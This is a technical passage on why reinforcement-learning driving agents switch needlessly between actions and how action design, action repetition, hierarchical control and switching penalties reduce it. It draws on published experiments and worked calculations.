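The robot that kept switching between going left and right around an obstacle until it crashed had two almost equally good options. A car behind a slow vehicle in the middle lane can face the same choice if both neighbouring lanes are free. When the two options have exactly equal values, even a perfect network's estimates give no basis for choosing between them.

de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, reproduced such a crash with DQN. Their simulated vehicle moved forward at a constant speed towards an obstacle on the midline of its path, with five sideways speeds to choose from: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The reward was the same on both sides. The trained policy passed on the left when the vehicle was left of the midline, and on the right when it was to the right.

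The researchers then added errors of up to 0.1 to the measured sideways position. Vehicles that started 0.15 to the left or right of the midline got past the obstacle. One that started on the midline crashed because the errors kept making it appear to be on the opposite side from its true position, so it steered back towards the midline and never got far enough to either side. This single example doesn't show how often such crashes happen, but de Priester and colleagues argue that such behaviour can arise however small the errors are.

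When symmetry is a cause, the agent switches between opposite manoeuvres close to the line of symmetry. An engineer can test this by breaking the symmetry, for example by moving the car half a metre to one side or closing one of the two lanes. If the agent then commits to one side, symmetry was part of the cause. Repeating the original scene with exact measurements shows whether noise was needed as well. On real roads, overtaking rules often favour one side, and a reward that includes them may remove many of these ties between the two sides.

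### Delays and a state without memory

If a car responds late, even a reasonable agent can overcorrect. The agent selects acceleration, observes no change in speed, selects it again, and ends up going too fast. Suppose it accelerates at 1 m/s² whenever its measured speed is too low and brakes at 1 m/s² whenever it is too high. If the measurement is half a second old, the car overshoots the target speed by 0.5 m/s in each direction and completes a full cycle every two seconds. Doubling the delay doubles the overshoot and the period.

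When Barbara and colleagues added a 0.1-second delay to the pendulum, the ordinary policy could no longer keep it upright, but the bounded policy could. Delays can also influence the choice of decision interval. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* describes a system that regulates how quickly warehouse machines release packages. Each change takes time to affect the rest of the line. The system's designers averaged the settings over fixed intervals, partly because changing them too often could worsen the delayed feedback and cause instability. They give this as a reason for the design, not as a measured result.

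A state that omits the agent's previous command causes a related problem. The Highway simulator's table lists positions and speeds, but not the target speed. A car at 27 m/s may be accelerating towards 30 or braking towards 25, and its row in the table looks the same in both cases. IDLE lets the car continue to 30 in the first case and to 25 in the second, but the network gives IDLE the same Q-value in both, so that value can be wrong for each. The table also omits the target lane, although the car's sideways speed hints at it.

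Delay typically makes the agent switch at regular intervals, with the car's speed or position overshooting each time. An engineer can test for this by changing the delay in the simulator and checking whether the time between switches changes too. To find out whether the state should include the previous action, the engineer can search the recorded drives for pairs of moments with nearly the same state and the same new action but different previous actions. If the car then moves differently, the previous action carries information that the agent needs. Adding the previous action to the state and retraining shows how much of the switching came from leaving it out.

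### A reward that puts no price on switching

If the reward does not penalise switching, the agent should switch for any gain, however small. This makes most of the causes above worse, because the agent has no incentive to keep its current action when another is almost equally good.

In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to guide two simulated aircraft along their routes. Every six seconds, it could turn one aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The reward mostly depended on each aircraft's distance from the centre of its route. Being one nautical mile off reduced the reward by only about 0.03 per step, but there was no penalty for turning the aircraft back. In the paper's example, the policy gave an instruction at almost every step and often alternated between left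 and right. It averaged 113 instructions per episode over 100 test episodes.

Carvell and colleagues then trained a second policy with a penalty for giving instructions too close together. It averaged 14.5 instructions, 87% fewer than the first policy. The penalty may not explain the whole drop, because the second policy also received a bonus for staying under 30 instructions per aircraft. The instruction count also differs from the action oscillation ratio, since seven right turns in a row count as seven instructions but involve no switches.

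The experiment does help rule out another explanation, that the policy oscillates because it can't account for turns in progress. The state measured each required turn from the heading the aircraft had already been told to follow, rather than from its current heading, so the policy could account for those turns, but it still oscillated.

When the reward doesn't penalize switching, the agent changes its action for gains too small to matter to a passenger. Adding a switching penalty and retraining can't identify the cause on its own, because a penalty also suppresses switches that come from noise or estimation errors. A better test is to calculate the optimal policy exactly, without a network, in a small version of the driving task with the same reward and actions. If that policy also switches often, the reward or the action list is at fault, and a more accurate network would still switch often.

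### Which test to run first

It makes sense to start with tests that need no retraining. The first is to run the agent greedily, because random sampling can hide every other pattern. The engineer can then use the recorded states to examine action gaps, disagreement between saved networks and sensitivity to noise. Testing special scenes, such as a lorry at a listed speed or an obstacle slightly to one side, takes a little more work. Retraining should come last, because it needs several random seeds for each version.

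The reductions measured for each cause won't sum to the original switching rate, because some causes produce switches only in combination. Suppose an agent switches at 30% of its decisions with noisy sensors, at 12% with exact measurements, and at 10% with noisy sensors and the average of several networks. Removing the noise cuts the rate by 18 percentage points and averaging cuts it by 20, which together exceed the original 30. Many of the switches needed both a near-tie between actions and a sensor error, so either change would have prevented them. The engineer can then choose the change that delays necessary reactions least.

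## Choosing the actions and how long each one lasts

An engineer can prevent some needless switching before training starts by choosing the action list and the decision interval carefully. These choices determine how often the agent has to alternate between actions and how far the car moves each time it does. Most of the remedies below make the car slower to react.

### Choosing rates of change

When a Highway agent picks FASTER, the car's acceleration jumps at once. An agent can instead choose the jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes. Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026), in *MILER*, trained such an agent in simulation and then ran it on two real vehicles. At each decision, it picks one of five values for jerk, up to 2 m/s³ in either direction, and one of five for the change in steering rate. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that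 limits how much each update can change the policy.

The vehicle adds up these choices over time. With a decision interval $\Delta t$ and a chosen jerk $j_t$, the acceleration and speed at the next decision are

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + j_t\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,j_t\,\Delta t^2$$

Steinecker and colleagues argue that even coarse choices give smooth motion after two such integrations. A simple calculation supports this. If an agent alternates between +2 and −2 m/s³ every tenth of a second, the acceleration only varies between −0.1 and +0.1 m/s², which few passengers would notice. If it alternates once a second, the acceleration varies between −1 and +1 m/s², which is close to the limit of what passengers accept but far below the 8.3 m/s² that FASTER can produce.

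An agent that chooses rates of change can also reach values between those in a coarse action list, such as the list that made a Highway agent alternate between actions behind a lorry travelling at 27 m/s. If the action is jerk, one second at +2 m/s³ followed by one second at −2 m/s³ takes the car from 25 to 27 m/s, and zero jerk then holds that speed. The action changes twice during this smooth manoeuvre, so the agent's oscillation ratio isn't comparable with that of an agent that picks target speeds.

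On a 3-kilometre track with hairpin bends, barriers, containers and tall grass, the two vehicles covered 17.3 km without human intervention and reached 33.6 km/h. The researchers saw no notable oscillation. On its last lap, in rain and poor light, one vehicle stopped at a gap it had driven through on the previous lap, because its perception system showed the gap as too narrow. The agent's training had included no moving traffic.

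The smooth driving had other causes besides the choice of actions. The reward penalised acceleration and fast steering, and the state included the previous action, which the Highway simulator's table omits. In the tests on real vehicles, the agent drove a simulated vehicle, and separate controllers made the real one follow it. When the researchers sent the agent's commands straight to the real vehicle instead, it sometimes oscillated strongly and reacted late, and in one test it missed the first bend and stopped in front of an obstacle. They did not train a comparison agent that chose acceleration directly, so the experiment can't show how much the action set contributed.

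A limit on jerk lengthens the braking distance. Steinecker and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 km/h needs at least 21.4 m to stop if jerk is limited to 2 m/s³ and deceleration to 2 m/s². The jerk limit accounts for about 4 m of that. The effect would be much larger on a car that could brake at 7 m/s², which would stop in 5 m if it braked fully at once but would need 16 m under the same jerk limit. If the agent is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the hazard appears, it needs one second to bring the acceleration back to zero, and its stopping distance grows from 21 to 35 m. A separate emergency brake that ignores the jerk limit would avoid this added distance.

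### Combining a lane choice with continuous acceleration

The Highway simulator's five actions let an agent change its lane or its speed at each decision, but not both. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (Zhang, Li and Zhou, 2026) gives an example of the problem this separation can cause. A car is trying to move into a lane where another car is level with it and travelling at the same speed. There is room ahead of and behind the other car, but a rule that covers only lane changes will keep rejecting the move because it never adjusts the first car's speed to reach either gap.

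Zhang, Li and Zhou's agent chooses whether to change lanes left, change lanes right or stay in lane, and at the same time sets continuous values for forward and sideways acceleration. For a lane change, the sideways acceleration must be between 0.01 and 0.3 m/s² in the chosen direction. For staying in lane, it can be at most 0.01 m/s² either way. They argue against replacing the continuous values with a list of fixed ones, because a precise list would have to be very long and a network that treats the entries as separate actions loses the information that neighbouring values are similar.

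The 0.3 m/s² limit makes a needless switch from left to right mild enough that most passengers would tolerate it. But the car then needs at least seven seconds to cross a lane 3.75 metres wide, so it can't swerve around a sudden obstacle. The labels also become harder to interpret, because the car has to accelerate to the right to cancel its sideways speed at the end of a lane change to the left, and staying in lane allows too little acceleration for that. Every ordinary lane change therefore includes a switch between left and right, and an engineer would have to count reversals from the car's path instead of from the agent's choices.

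### Committing to a manoeuvre

The agent can also choose a manoeuvre at long intervals while a lower level controls the car at short ones. Jin and colleagues argue that choosing everything at short intervals makes the driving fluctuate, while doing so at long intervals makes the car respond too slowly. They trained two policies together to avoid both problems.

Once a second, the upper policy chooses a lane (left, current or right) and how far ahead the car should reach that lane's centre. A smooth curve then joins the car's position to this target. Every 0.1 seconds, the lower policy sets a steering angle of up to 30 degrees and an acceleration of up to 3 m/s² in either direction, using the curve as part of its input. It can brake in the middle of a lane change without waiting for the upper policy. The upper policy's reward is usually the average of the lower policy's rewards during that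 second. After a collision or a departure from the road, the upper policy receives the full penalty instead, because averaging would dilute it.

A separate program calculates a risk score $K$ for the planned path from its distance to as many as six surrounding vehicles, giving more weight to points close to the car. The upper policy has to choose again early if

$$\text{violation} \;\lor\; (i = n_{\max}) \;\lor\; \left(\eta K_{\text{now}} \geq K_{\text{th}} \,\land\, \eta K_{\text{start}} < K_{\text{th}}\right)$$

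A violation is crashing or leaving the road, $i$ counts the lower policy's steps, and $n_{\max}$ is the normal length of a manoeuvre (ten steps here). The last condition ends a manoeuvre that looked safe at the start if its risk has since reached the threshold $K_{\text{th}}$. The weight $\eta$ rises during training so that the agent doesn't become too cautious early on.

If the risk is already too high when a manoeuvre starts, the safety mechanism replaces the upper policy's choice with a safer one, and the interrupt then doesn't end the manoeuvre early if the risk later rises. The lower policy has to deal with the danger alone. It compares its own command with that of a conservative rule-based controller and uses the one with the higher estimated value.

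Jin and colleagues trained every method for 2,000 episodes with five random seeds, on a three-lane road in the Highway simulator. They tested each method over 100 episodes of up to 100 seconds. Their method is MTHRL-H, and MTHRL-HS is the version with the safety mechanism. In the table, steering (in radians) and acceleration (in m/s²) are averages of absolute values, speed is in m/s, and lane changes are per episode.

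| Method | What the agent chooses | Speed | Lane changes | Steering | Acceleration | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Commands only | 8.87 | 1.11 | 0.086 | 0.98 | 0.01% |
| Gen-H-RL | Manoeuvre, with a fixed controller below | 10.43 | 6.22 | 0.022 | 0.42 | 0.33% |
| Class-HRL | Manoeuvre and commands, same interval | 9.99 | 5.68 | 0.044 | 0.59 | 0.29% |
| RL-PTA | Path and commands, same interval | 11.21 | 7.89 | 0.024 | 0.54 | 0.10% |
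| MHRL-I | Manoeuvre and commands, two intervals | 11.03 | 7.62 | 0.039 | 0.49 | 0.09% |
| Skill-Critic | Path and commands, two intervals | 11.15 | 7.15 | 0.023 | 0.50 | 0.11% |
| MTHRL-H | Lane, path and commands, two intervals | 12.68 | 8.19 | 0.012 | 0.31 | 0.07% |
| MTHRL-HS | The same, with the safety mechanism | 12.61 | 8.03 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.03% |

They repeated the test with HighD, a set of recordings of real motorway traffic, where the roads were less crowded.

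| Method | Speed | Lane changes | Steering | Acceleration | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.22 | 0.68 | 0.081 | 1.08 | 0.02% |
| Gen-H-RL | 13.08 | 5.73 | 0.030 | 0.36 | 0.20% |
| Class-HRL | 12.82 | 5.55 | 0.041 | 0.74 | 0.21% |
| RL-PTA | 15.01 | 6.96 | 0.022 | 0.60 | 0.05% |
| MHRL-I | 14.13 | 7.42 | 0.028 | 0.53 | 0.08% |
| Skill-Critic | 14.80 | 7.08 | 0.021 | 0.59 | 0.05% |
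| MTHRL-H | 16.18 | 7.39 | 0.013 | 0.37 | 0.05% |
| MTHRL-HS | 16.09 | 7.07 | 0.013 | 0.32 | 0.02% |

The best evidence for using two intervals comes from comparing Class-HRL with MHRL-I. Both methods choose a manoeuvre and then learn the commands, and according to the researchers' classification they differ only in their intervals. With two intervals, average steering and acceleration were lower and collisions fell by more than half in both tests, even though the car drove faster and changed lanes more often.

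PPO, the over-conservative baseline mentioned earlier, had the largest steering and acceleration values in both tests, but no other method had a lower collision rate in either. The other figures support Jin and colleagues' explanation. In the simulator, the PPO agent drove about 30% slower than MTHRL-HS and changed lanes about once per episode, so it had few chances to collide. Gen-H-RL, by contrast, had the lowest acceleration of the six baselines and the highest collision rate in the simulator. Its learned policy chooses the manoeuvre and a fixed controller carries it out, which makes its design the closest to the Highway simulator's default.

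The collision rates are hard to interpret because the researchers don't say what they are a percentage of. They can't be percentages of 100 episodes, since a single crash would be 1%. If they are crashes per second of driving, 0.01% is about one crash in 100 full-length episodes and 0.03% is about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between 0.03% and 0.33% would be much less likely to be due to chance.

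Average steering and acceleration also don't measure oscillation directly. A car that brakes firmly for good reason gets a higher value than one that keeps starting and abandoning gentle lane changes. Jin and colleagues count lane changes as a sign of efficiency and don't report how many the car reversed. They don't test the early-termination rule without the rest of the safety mechanism, so its contribution to the lower collision rate is unknown.

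### Repeating each action for a fixed time

The simplest form of commitment is to repeat every action for a fixed number of steps. Researchers call this *frame skipping*, because in Atari games the agent ignores the frames in between. Early DQN agents acted on every fourth frame to save computation. In *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) note that later agents scored better in some games when they repeated actions for up to 180 frames. As early as 1994, Buckland and Lawrence observed that a good controller on a race track needs to change its action only at certain points, such as the start of a bend.

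Repeating actions can help an agent learn. The agent explores further, because a random action repeated ten times takes it somewhere new, whereas ten different random actions may cancel out. It also needs fewer decisions to reach the same outcome, so errors in its value estimates have fewer chances to add up. For a driving agent, repetition also widens the action gap, which, as shown earlier, is roughly proportional to the decision interval. Holding each action five times as long makes the gap about five times as large and easier for the network to detect.

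Repeating each action for longer can make each swing larger if the agent still alternates. Suppose a car alternates between sideways accelerations of 1 m/s² to the left and right. If each lasts 0.1 seconds, the car moves back and forth by a quarter of a centimetre. If each lasts a second, it moves by 25 centimetres. Yet an oscillation ratio logged every 0.1 seconds would fall from 1.0 to about 0.1.

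The best length depends on the task and the amount of training data. In *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues (2020) trained agents from the same recorded data with several values of *persistence*, their term for the number of steps $k$ for which an agent holds each action. The table gives average returns over 20 runs, and higher is better.

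| Task | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ | $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 169.9 | 176.5 | 239.5 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Lunar Lander | −165.8 | −12.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −44.1 |
| Mountain Car | −111.1 | −103.6 | −97.2 | −93.6 | −94.4 |
| Pendulum | −116.7 | −113.1 | −153.8 | −283.1 | −338.9 |

Holding each action for four steps raised the Cartpole return by about 40%, but holding it for eight steps made control impossible. Performance can therefore drop abruptly, and even when a longer hold helps, a slightly longer one may not. In a financial trading task, longer holds gave better results when the agent had little data, but acting at every step was best when it had plenty. Metelli and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that a policy trained with long holds sometimes performed better when they ran it with shorter ones. A driving team could easily try this,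 and it might keep some of the training benefit of long holds without the slow reactions on the road.

### The price of inertia

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues measure how well a task tolerates repetition by the most that a single extra repetition can cost. They call this the *price of inertia*:

$$\Delta_M = \max_{s,a}\left(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a^2)\right)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards, and $Q^*(s,a^2)$ is the return from taking it twice and then acting optimally. From this they derive a limit on how much return the best possible policy loses if it has to hold every action for $d$ steps.

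Holding an action for $d$ steps adds $d-1$ repetitions, each costing at most $\Delta_M$. Because later rewards count for less, the total cost of one hold is at most

$$\Delta_M\left(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{d-2}\right) = \Delta_M\,\frac{1-\gamma^{d-1}}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent may pay this again every $d$ steps, with a discount of $\gamma^d$ each time. Adding up these payments multiplies the cost by $1/(1-\gamma^d)$, so

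$$\max_s\left(V^*(s) - V^*_d(s)\right) \leq \Delta_M\,\frac{1-\gamma^{d-1}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^d)}$$

where $V^*$ is the best return without forced repetition and $V^*_d$ is the best return with it. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most about 50 times $\Delta_M$ when $d$ is 2, 80 times when it is 5 and 90 times when it is 10. It never exceeds 100 times. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove that some tasks reach the limit exactly, although they expect most to lose much less.

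Forced repetition can still be worthwhile for an agent with imperfect estimates. If its Q-values for the task with repetition are wrong by at most $\epsilon$, acting greedily on them loses at most a further $2\epsilon\gamma^d/(1-\gamma^d)$, which shrinks as $d$ grows. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.005$, the loss without repetition is at most 0.99. Holding each action for five steps reduces the maximum loss from estimation errors to 0.19, but inertia can add a loss of up to $80\Delta_M$. The bound on the total loss is then 0.60 if $\Delta_M$ is 0.005, which is better than the bound without repetition, but 1.80 if $\Delta_M$ is 0.02, which is worse.

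The guarantee is almost useless for a car in traffic, because $\Delta_M$ is the largest loss of return that repeating any action can cause in any state, including the worst possible moment to repeat FASTER. If one more second of FASTER makes a crash unavoidable, the agent may lose the entire remaining return, about 25 in the earlier example of the car behind the lorry. The formula then allows a loss of over 1,000, far more than the agent could ever collect. $\Delta_M$ is small on an empty road, where the agent can undo almost any action. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues show that it is at most four times the largest reward for a single step if every action is reversible and has a predictable result.

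Metelli and colleagues derive a similar limit on the lost return for a given policy, but they average over the states the policy visits instead of using the worst case. The limit depends on how fast the state changes and on how differently the policy acts in similar states. Averaging makes the estimate more realistic but can hide a rare hazard. With either formula, the car still needs to be tested in dangerous scenes.

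Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues tested their theory in a grid world with pits, where they varied the penalty for falling in to control how much inertia reduced the return. At every penalty, the best possible return fell as actions were held for longer. But when pairs of neighbouring squares shared Q-values, which imitates the errors of a network, agents that repeated actions learned better policies than those that didn't. The optimal routes near the pits also changed when the agent had to hold each action for three steps. A driving agent trained with long holds might similarly learn to keep larger gaps, which would be safer but slower.

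### Letting the agent choose how long to repeat

A fixed duration is a compromise, because an agent may need to hold actions briefly in dense traffic and longer on an open road. In *Learning to Repeat*, Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran (2017) added a second policy that chooses the duration. Their method, FiGAR, picks an action and a number of steps, repeats the action for that many steps, and then picks both again. In the racing simulator TORCS, a FiGAR agent with durations of up to 15 steps completed 20 laps and collected more than nine times the reward of the same algorithm without FiGAR. Sharma and colleagues also observed smoother driving, but did not measure it.

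Once a FiGAR agent starts repeating an action, it can't stop early. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and say an agent needs to be able to stop when the environment changes unexpectedly. Their test environments were largely predictable, so an agent could learn when a long repetition was safe. Real roads are less predictable, because the driver ahead may brake at any moment.

FiGAR also chooses the duration without taking the chosen action into account. Ten steps may be a good duration for IDLE but a dangerous one for FASTER. Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *TempoRL*, correct this by choosing the action first and then estimating a *skip value* for each duration $j$:

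$$Q(s,j \mid a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_j + \gamma^j\,Q(s_{t+j},a_{t+j})\right]$$

Here $G_j = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{j-1} r_{t+j-1}$ is the discounted reward from the $j$ steps, so the skip value is the return from taking action $a$ for $j$ steps and then choosing normally. Training works as follows:

1. In state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, usually the one with the highest Q-value.
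2. It picks a duration $j$, usually the one with the highest skip value for that action.
3. It takes the action for $j$ steps. After each step, it updates the ordinary Q-value as in DQN.
4. It lists every shorter stretch within the repetition. Three steps contain three stretches of one step, two of two steps and one of three steps. In general there are $j(j+1)/2$.
5. For each stretch, it moves the skip value a small way, set by the learning rate $\alpha$, towards the reward collected plus the discounted value of the best action at the end:

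$$Q(s,j \mid a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,j \mid a) + \alpha\left[G_j + \gamma^j \max_{a'}Q(s_{t+j},a')\right]$$

Suppose the agent collects a reward of 0.5 at each of three steps and the best action in the final state has a value of 25. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 1.485 + 24.257 = 25.742. If the old skip value was 25.00 and the learning rate is 0.1, the update raises it to 25.07.

TempoRL often learned quickly. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, DQN made about 25 crossings per game, while TempoRL came close to the maximum of 34 because it also learned to avoid the cars. In the pendulum task, however, where holding a push too long overshoots the balance point, both repetition methods learned more slowly than the ordinary agent. The scores below measure the return over all of training, and the ordinary agent scored 0.92.

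| Longest repetition allowed | TempoRL | FiGAR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 10 steps | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| 20 steps | 0.88 | 0.24 |

TempoRL learned to avoid the harmful durations, whereas FiGAR learned to choose long ones more often. However, Biedenkapp and colleagues counted how often an agent made a decision, not how often it changed its action, and an agent that decides half as often may still change its action at every decision.

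The skip value also gives the agent no lasting reason to prefer a long hold. If the estimates are exact, repeating an action for several steps is never worth more than taking it for one, because the agent can pick the same action again at the next step. When repeating is the right choice, all the durations therefore have the same value, and near-ties between durations replace the near-ties between actions. In one grid-world experiment, Biedenkapp and colleagues saw the number of decisions rise again late in training, which they attribute to their program choosing at random among durations that had reached equal values. Choosing the longest of several nearly equal durations would reduce the number of decisions but lengthen the time during which the car can't react.

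The skip values are useful even if the agent never repeats an action. The difference $Q(s,1 \mid a) - Q(s,2 \mid a)$ estimates how much expected return the agent would lose by repeating the action once more in the current state. An engineer could use this estimate to allow long holds only where the loss is close to zero, provided the network has been trained on enough dangerous states to estimate the loss there.

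Learned durations don't always beat a fixed one. In a simulated football game, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues trained a defender that repeated each action for 32 steps, and it outperformed a defender from a RoboCup-winning team. A version that learned its durations with a method based on FiGAR did considerably worse. Chen and colleagues included repetition methods among the baselines for their Policy Inertia Controller, which decides at every step whether to repeat the last action.

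### How far the car travels before it can respond

If the agent must commit to each action for one second, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 30 metres between decisions. When a hazard appears just after a decision, the agent can't respond until the car has covered that distance. If the hazard is equally likely to appear at any moment, the car travels an average of 15 metres before the agent can respond.

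The extra distance can turn a near miss into a severe crash. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s stops in 75 metres. If a stationary obstacle comes into view exactly 75 metres ahead just after a decision, the car can't start braking until the next decision, so it hits the obstacle. The table leaves out sensor and brake delays.

| Time until the next choice | Distance covered before braking | Speed at impact |
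|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 m | 6 m/s (22 km/h) |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 13 m/s (48 km/h) |
| 1 s | 30 m | 19 m/s (68 km/h) |
| 2 s | 60 m | 27 m/s (97 km/h) |

The same 30 metres matter when the agent follows another car. If both cars travel at 30 m/s and the one in front brakes to a stop, an agent that brakes equally hard but starts one second later needs 30 metres more to stop. That uses up the whole of a one-second gap, even before counting delays in the sensors and brakes.

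How long an action can safely be held also depends on the action. At 25 m/s, a car that holds its speed for a second (IDLE) and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops after 77 metres. If the agent had just picked FASTER instead, the car would reach 29 m/s before it could brake, according to the Highway simulator's speed formula, and would stop after 98 metres. An engineer could therefore allow longer holds for IDLE than for FASTER.

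Action durations that suit a video game can be far too long for a car. In the Atari experiments, TempoRL repeated an action for at most ten decisions. With the Highway simulator's one-second decision interval, a car travelling at 30 m/s would cover 300 metres in ten decisions. An engineer should set the limit on repetition in seconds or metres, and check it again whenever the decision interval changes.

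An interrupt removes most of the delay if it detects the hazard. Checking every 0.1 seconds, the interval at which Jin and colleagues monitor risk, reduces the distance travelled during the delay from 30 metres to 3. If the risk threshold is too high, the interrupt comes too late. If it is too low, the interrupt ends so many manoeuvres that the agent is again choosing actions at short intervals. A noisy risk score close to the threshold can also cause new oscillation, because each interruption gives the agent another chance to switch actions. Letting the interrupt only brake or cancel an acceleration, without reopening the choice of lane, would limit this. Some methods penalise the agent for ending a manoeuvre early, but in driving the penalty must never be high enough to discourage an emergency stop.

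The agent should also train with the interrupt that the car will use. If it trains without one, it completes every long hold, including those that lead to crashes, and may learn to avoid holds that would be safe with an interrupt. If the engineer trains the agent with a reliable interrupt and then removes or weakens it on the road, the agent will commit to long manoeuvres that the car can no longer abandon in time.

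## Making the agent pay for a switch

A *switching cost* subtracts an amount from the agent's reward each time it changes its action. The agent can still choose freely at every decision, whereas a fixed hold keeps the car on its current action even when a hazard appears. The term has another meaning in learning theory, where *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* (2021) uses it for the number of times an algorithm changes its whole policy during training.

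### The penalised reward

With a cost of $c$ per switch, the reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t = r(s_t,a_t) - c\,\mathbf{1}[a_t \neq a_{t-1}]$$

This reward depends on the previous action, so the state has to include it. Suppose the traffic is identical at two moments, but the agent has just picked IDLE at one and FASTER at the other. Picking FASTER now incurs a penalty of $c$ in the first case and none in the second. A network that receives only the traffic has to give FASTER the same Q-value in both cases, so it learns an average of the two and can't base its choice on the previous action. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi et al., 2019) notes that standard reinforcement learning theory applies to the penalised problem only once the state includes the previous action. For the Highway simulator's agent, this takes five extra inputs, with a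 1 for the previous action and a 0 for each of the others.

### Why the best policy keeps its action

Let $b$ be the previous action. Under the best policy, the value of choosing $a$ next is

$$\tilde Q(s,b,a) = r(s,a) - c\,\mathbf{1}[a \neq b] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a,a')\Big]$$

Only the middle term contains $b$, because at the next decision the previous action will be $a$, whatever $b$ was. If $G(s,a)$ stands for the other two terms together, then

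$$\tilde Q(s,b,a) = G(s,a) - c\,\mathbf{1}[a \neq b]$$

Keeping $b$ is therefore worth $G(s,b)$, and switching to another action $a$ is worth $G(s,a) - c$. The best policy switches only if

$$\max_{a \neq b} G(s,a) - G(s,b) > c$$

A switching penalty creates hysteresis. Suppose small changes in traffic make the difference in $G$ between FASTER and IDLE alternate between −0.02 and +0.02. Without a penalty, the agent switches actions each time the sign changes. With a penalty of 0.05, it keeps the action it picked first.

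### When a lane change pays for itself

A change of one lane in the Highway simulator takes two switches, from IDLE to LANE_LEFT and back to IDLE. At 0.05 each, they cost 0.10. Suppose the new lane earns 0.02 more per step, roughly what the default reward gives for driving 0.75 m/s faster. The lane change breaks even after

$$\frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.02} = 5 \text{ steps}$$

If the car will have to leave the new lane sooner than that, it should stay where it is.

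Discounting raises this number because the agent incurs the penalties at once and collects the gain later. The gain has to last six steps with a discount factor of 0.99 and eleven with 0.8. At 0.8, a slightly higher penalty of 0.06 per switch would rule out the lane change, because the discounted penalties for the two switches would total 0.108, while even a permanent gain of 0.02 per step would total only 0.10.

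Penalizing a change of action label creates a loophole. After LANE_LEFT, returning to IDLE incurs a penalty of 0.05, but choosing LANE_LEFT again incurs none and may take the car across a second lane. It is safer to penalize the agent whenever the target lane or target speed changes, and to include both targets in the state. A one-lane change then incurs one penalty, or two if the agent abandons it and switches the target back.

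Some reward functions for driving agents penalize lane changes but not other switches between actions. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, trained a DQN agent to choose between left, right and keeping its lane, with a reward for speed and a penalty for each lane change. Their state includes the current lane but not the previous action. The current lane is enough to produce hysteresis between lanes because it reflects the agent's earlier choices. A separate model controlled the car's speed. For an agent that also picks FASTER and SLOWER, a lane-change penalty would not penalize alternating between those two actions.

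### Choosing the cost

The break-even calculation also gives a starting value for $c$. If a manoeuvre takes $m$ switches and should be worthwhile when it gains $g$ per step for at least $n$ steps, then

$$c \approx \frac{n\,g}{m}$$

For a lane change that gains 2 m/s for five seconds, $g$ is about 0.053 under the default reward, so $c$ is about 0.13 with two switches.

Hazards limit how large the switching penalty $c$ can be. Suppose a crash would reduce the agent's remaining return by 25. With $c$ at 0.05, switching to SLOWER is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a crash by more than 0.2 percentage points, ignoring the penalty for switching back. With $c$ at 0.5, the reduction must exceed 2 percentage points, so the agent may brake later. An engineer can avoid this delay by penalizing switches away from SLOWER but not switches to it. The agent then still receives a penalty for needless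 braking, but only when it switches to another action.

The right penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) penalised agents for ending one learned behaviour and choosing another, and found that the penalty's effect depended on its size relative to the state values. Changing the decision interval can have a similar effect to rescaling the rewards. If the agent decides five times a second, the lane change above still breaks even after five seconds when the engineer scales down each reward to match, but after one second when the agent receives the full reward at every decision.

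These calculations only narrow the range of $c$. The engineer still has to train the agent with several values, using several random seeds for each, and compare the original return, the number of reversals and the reaction to hazards.

### Setting a limit on switching instead

It may be easier to say how often an agent should switch than to put a price on each switch. The engineer can ask for the highest return whose action oscillation ratio $\xi$ stays at or below a limit $k$. Harb and colleagues start from a similar problem, with a limit on total cost, and convert it into a penalty with a multiplier that they set by hand. Training can also adjust the multiplier, which here is $c$ itself. After each batch of drives,

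$$c \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; c + \beta(\hat\xi - k)\big)$$

where $\hat\xi$ is the measured ratio and $\beta$ is a small step size. If the limit is 0.10, the measured ratio is 0.25 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the cost rises by 0.015. It falls again when the agent switches less than the limit allows. SAC adjusts its temperature towards a target entropy in much the same way.

The multiplier $c$ needs to change slowly because the policy takes time to adapt to each new value. If $c$ rises too quickly, it overshoots, the agent stops changing lanes, and $c$ falls until the switching returns. Sometimes no value of $c$ gives exactly the chosen ratio, because a tiny increase can make a whole class of lane changes suboptimal at once.

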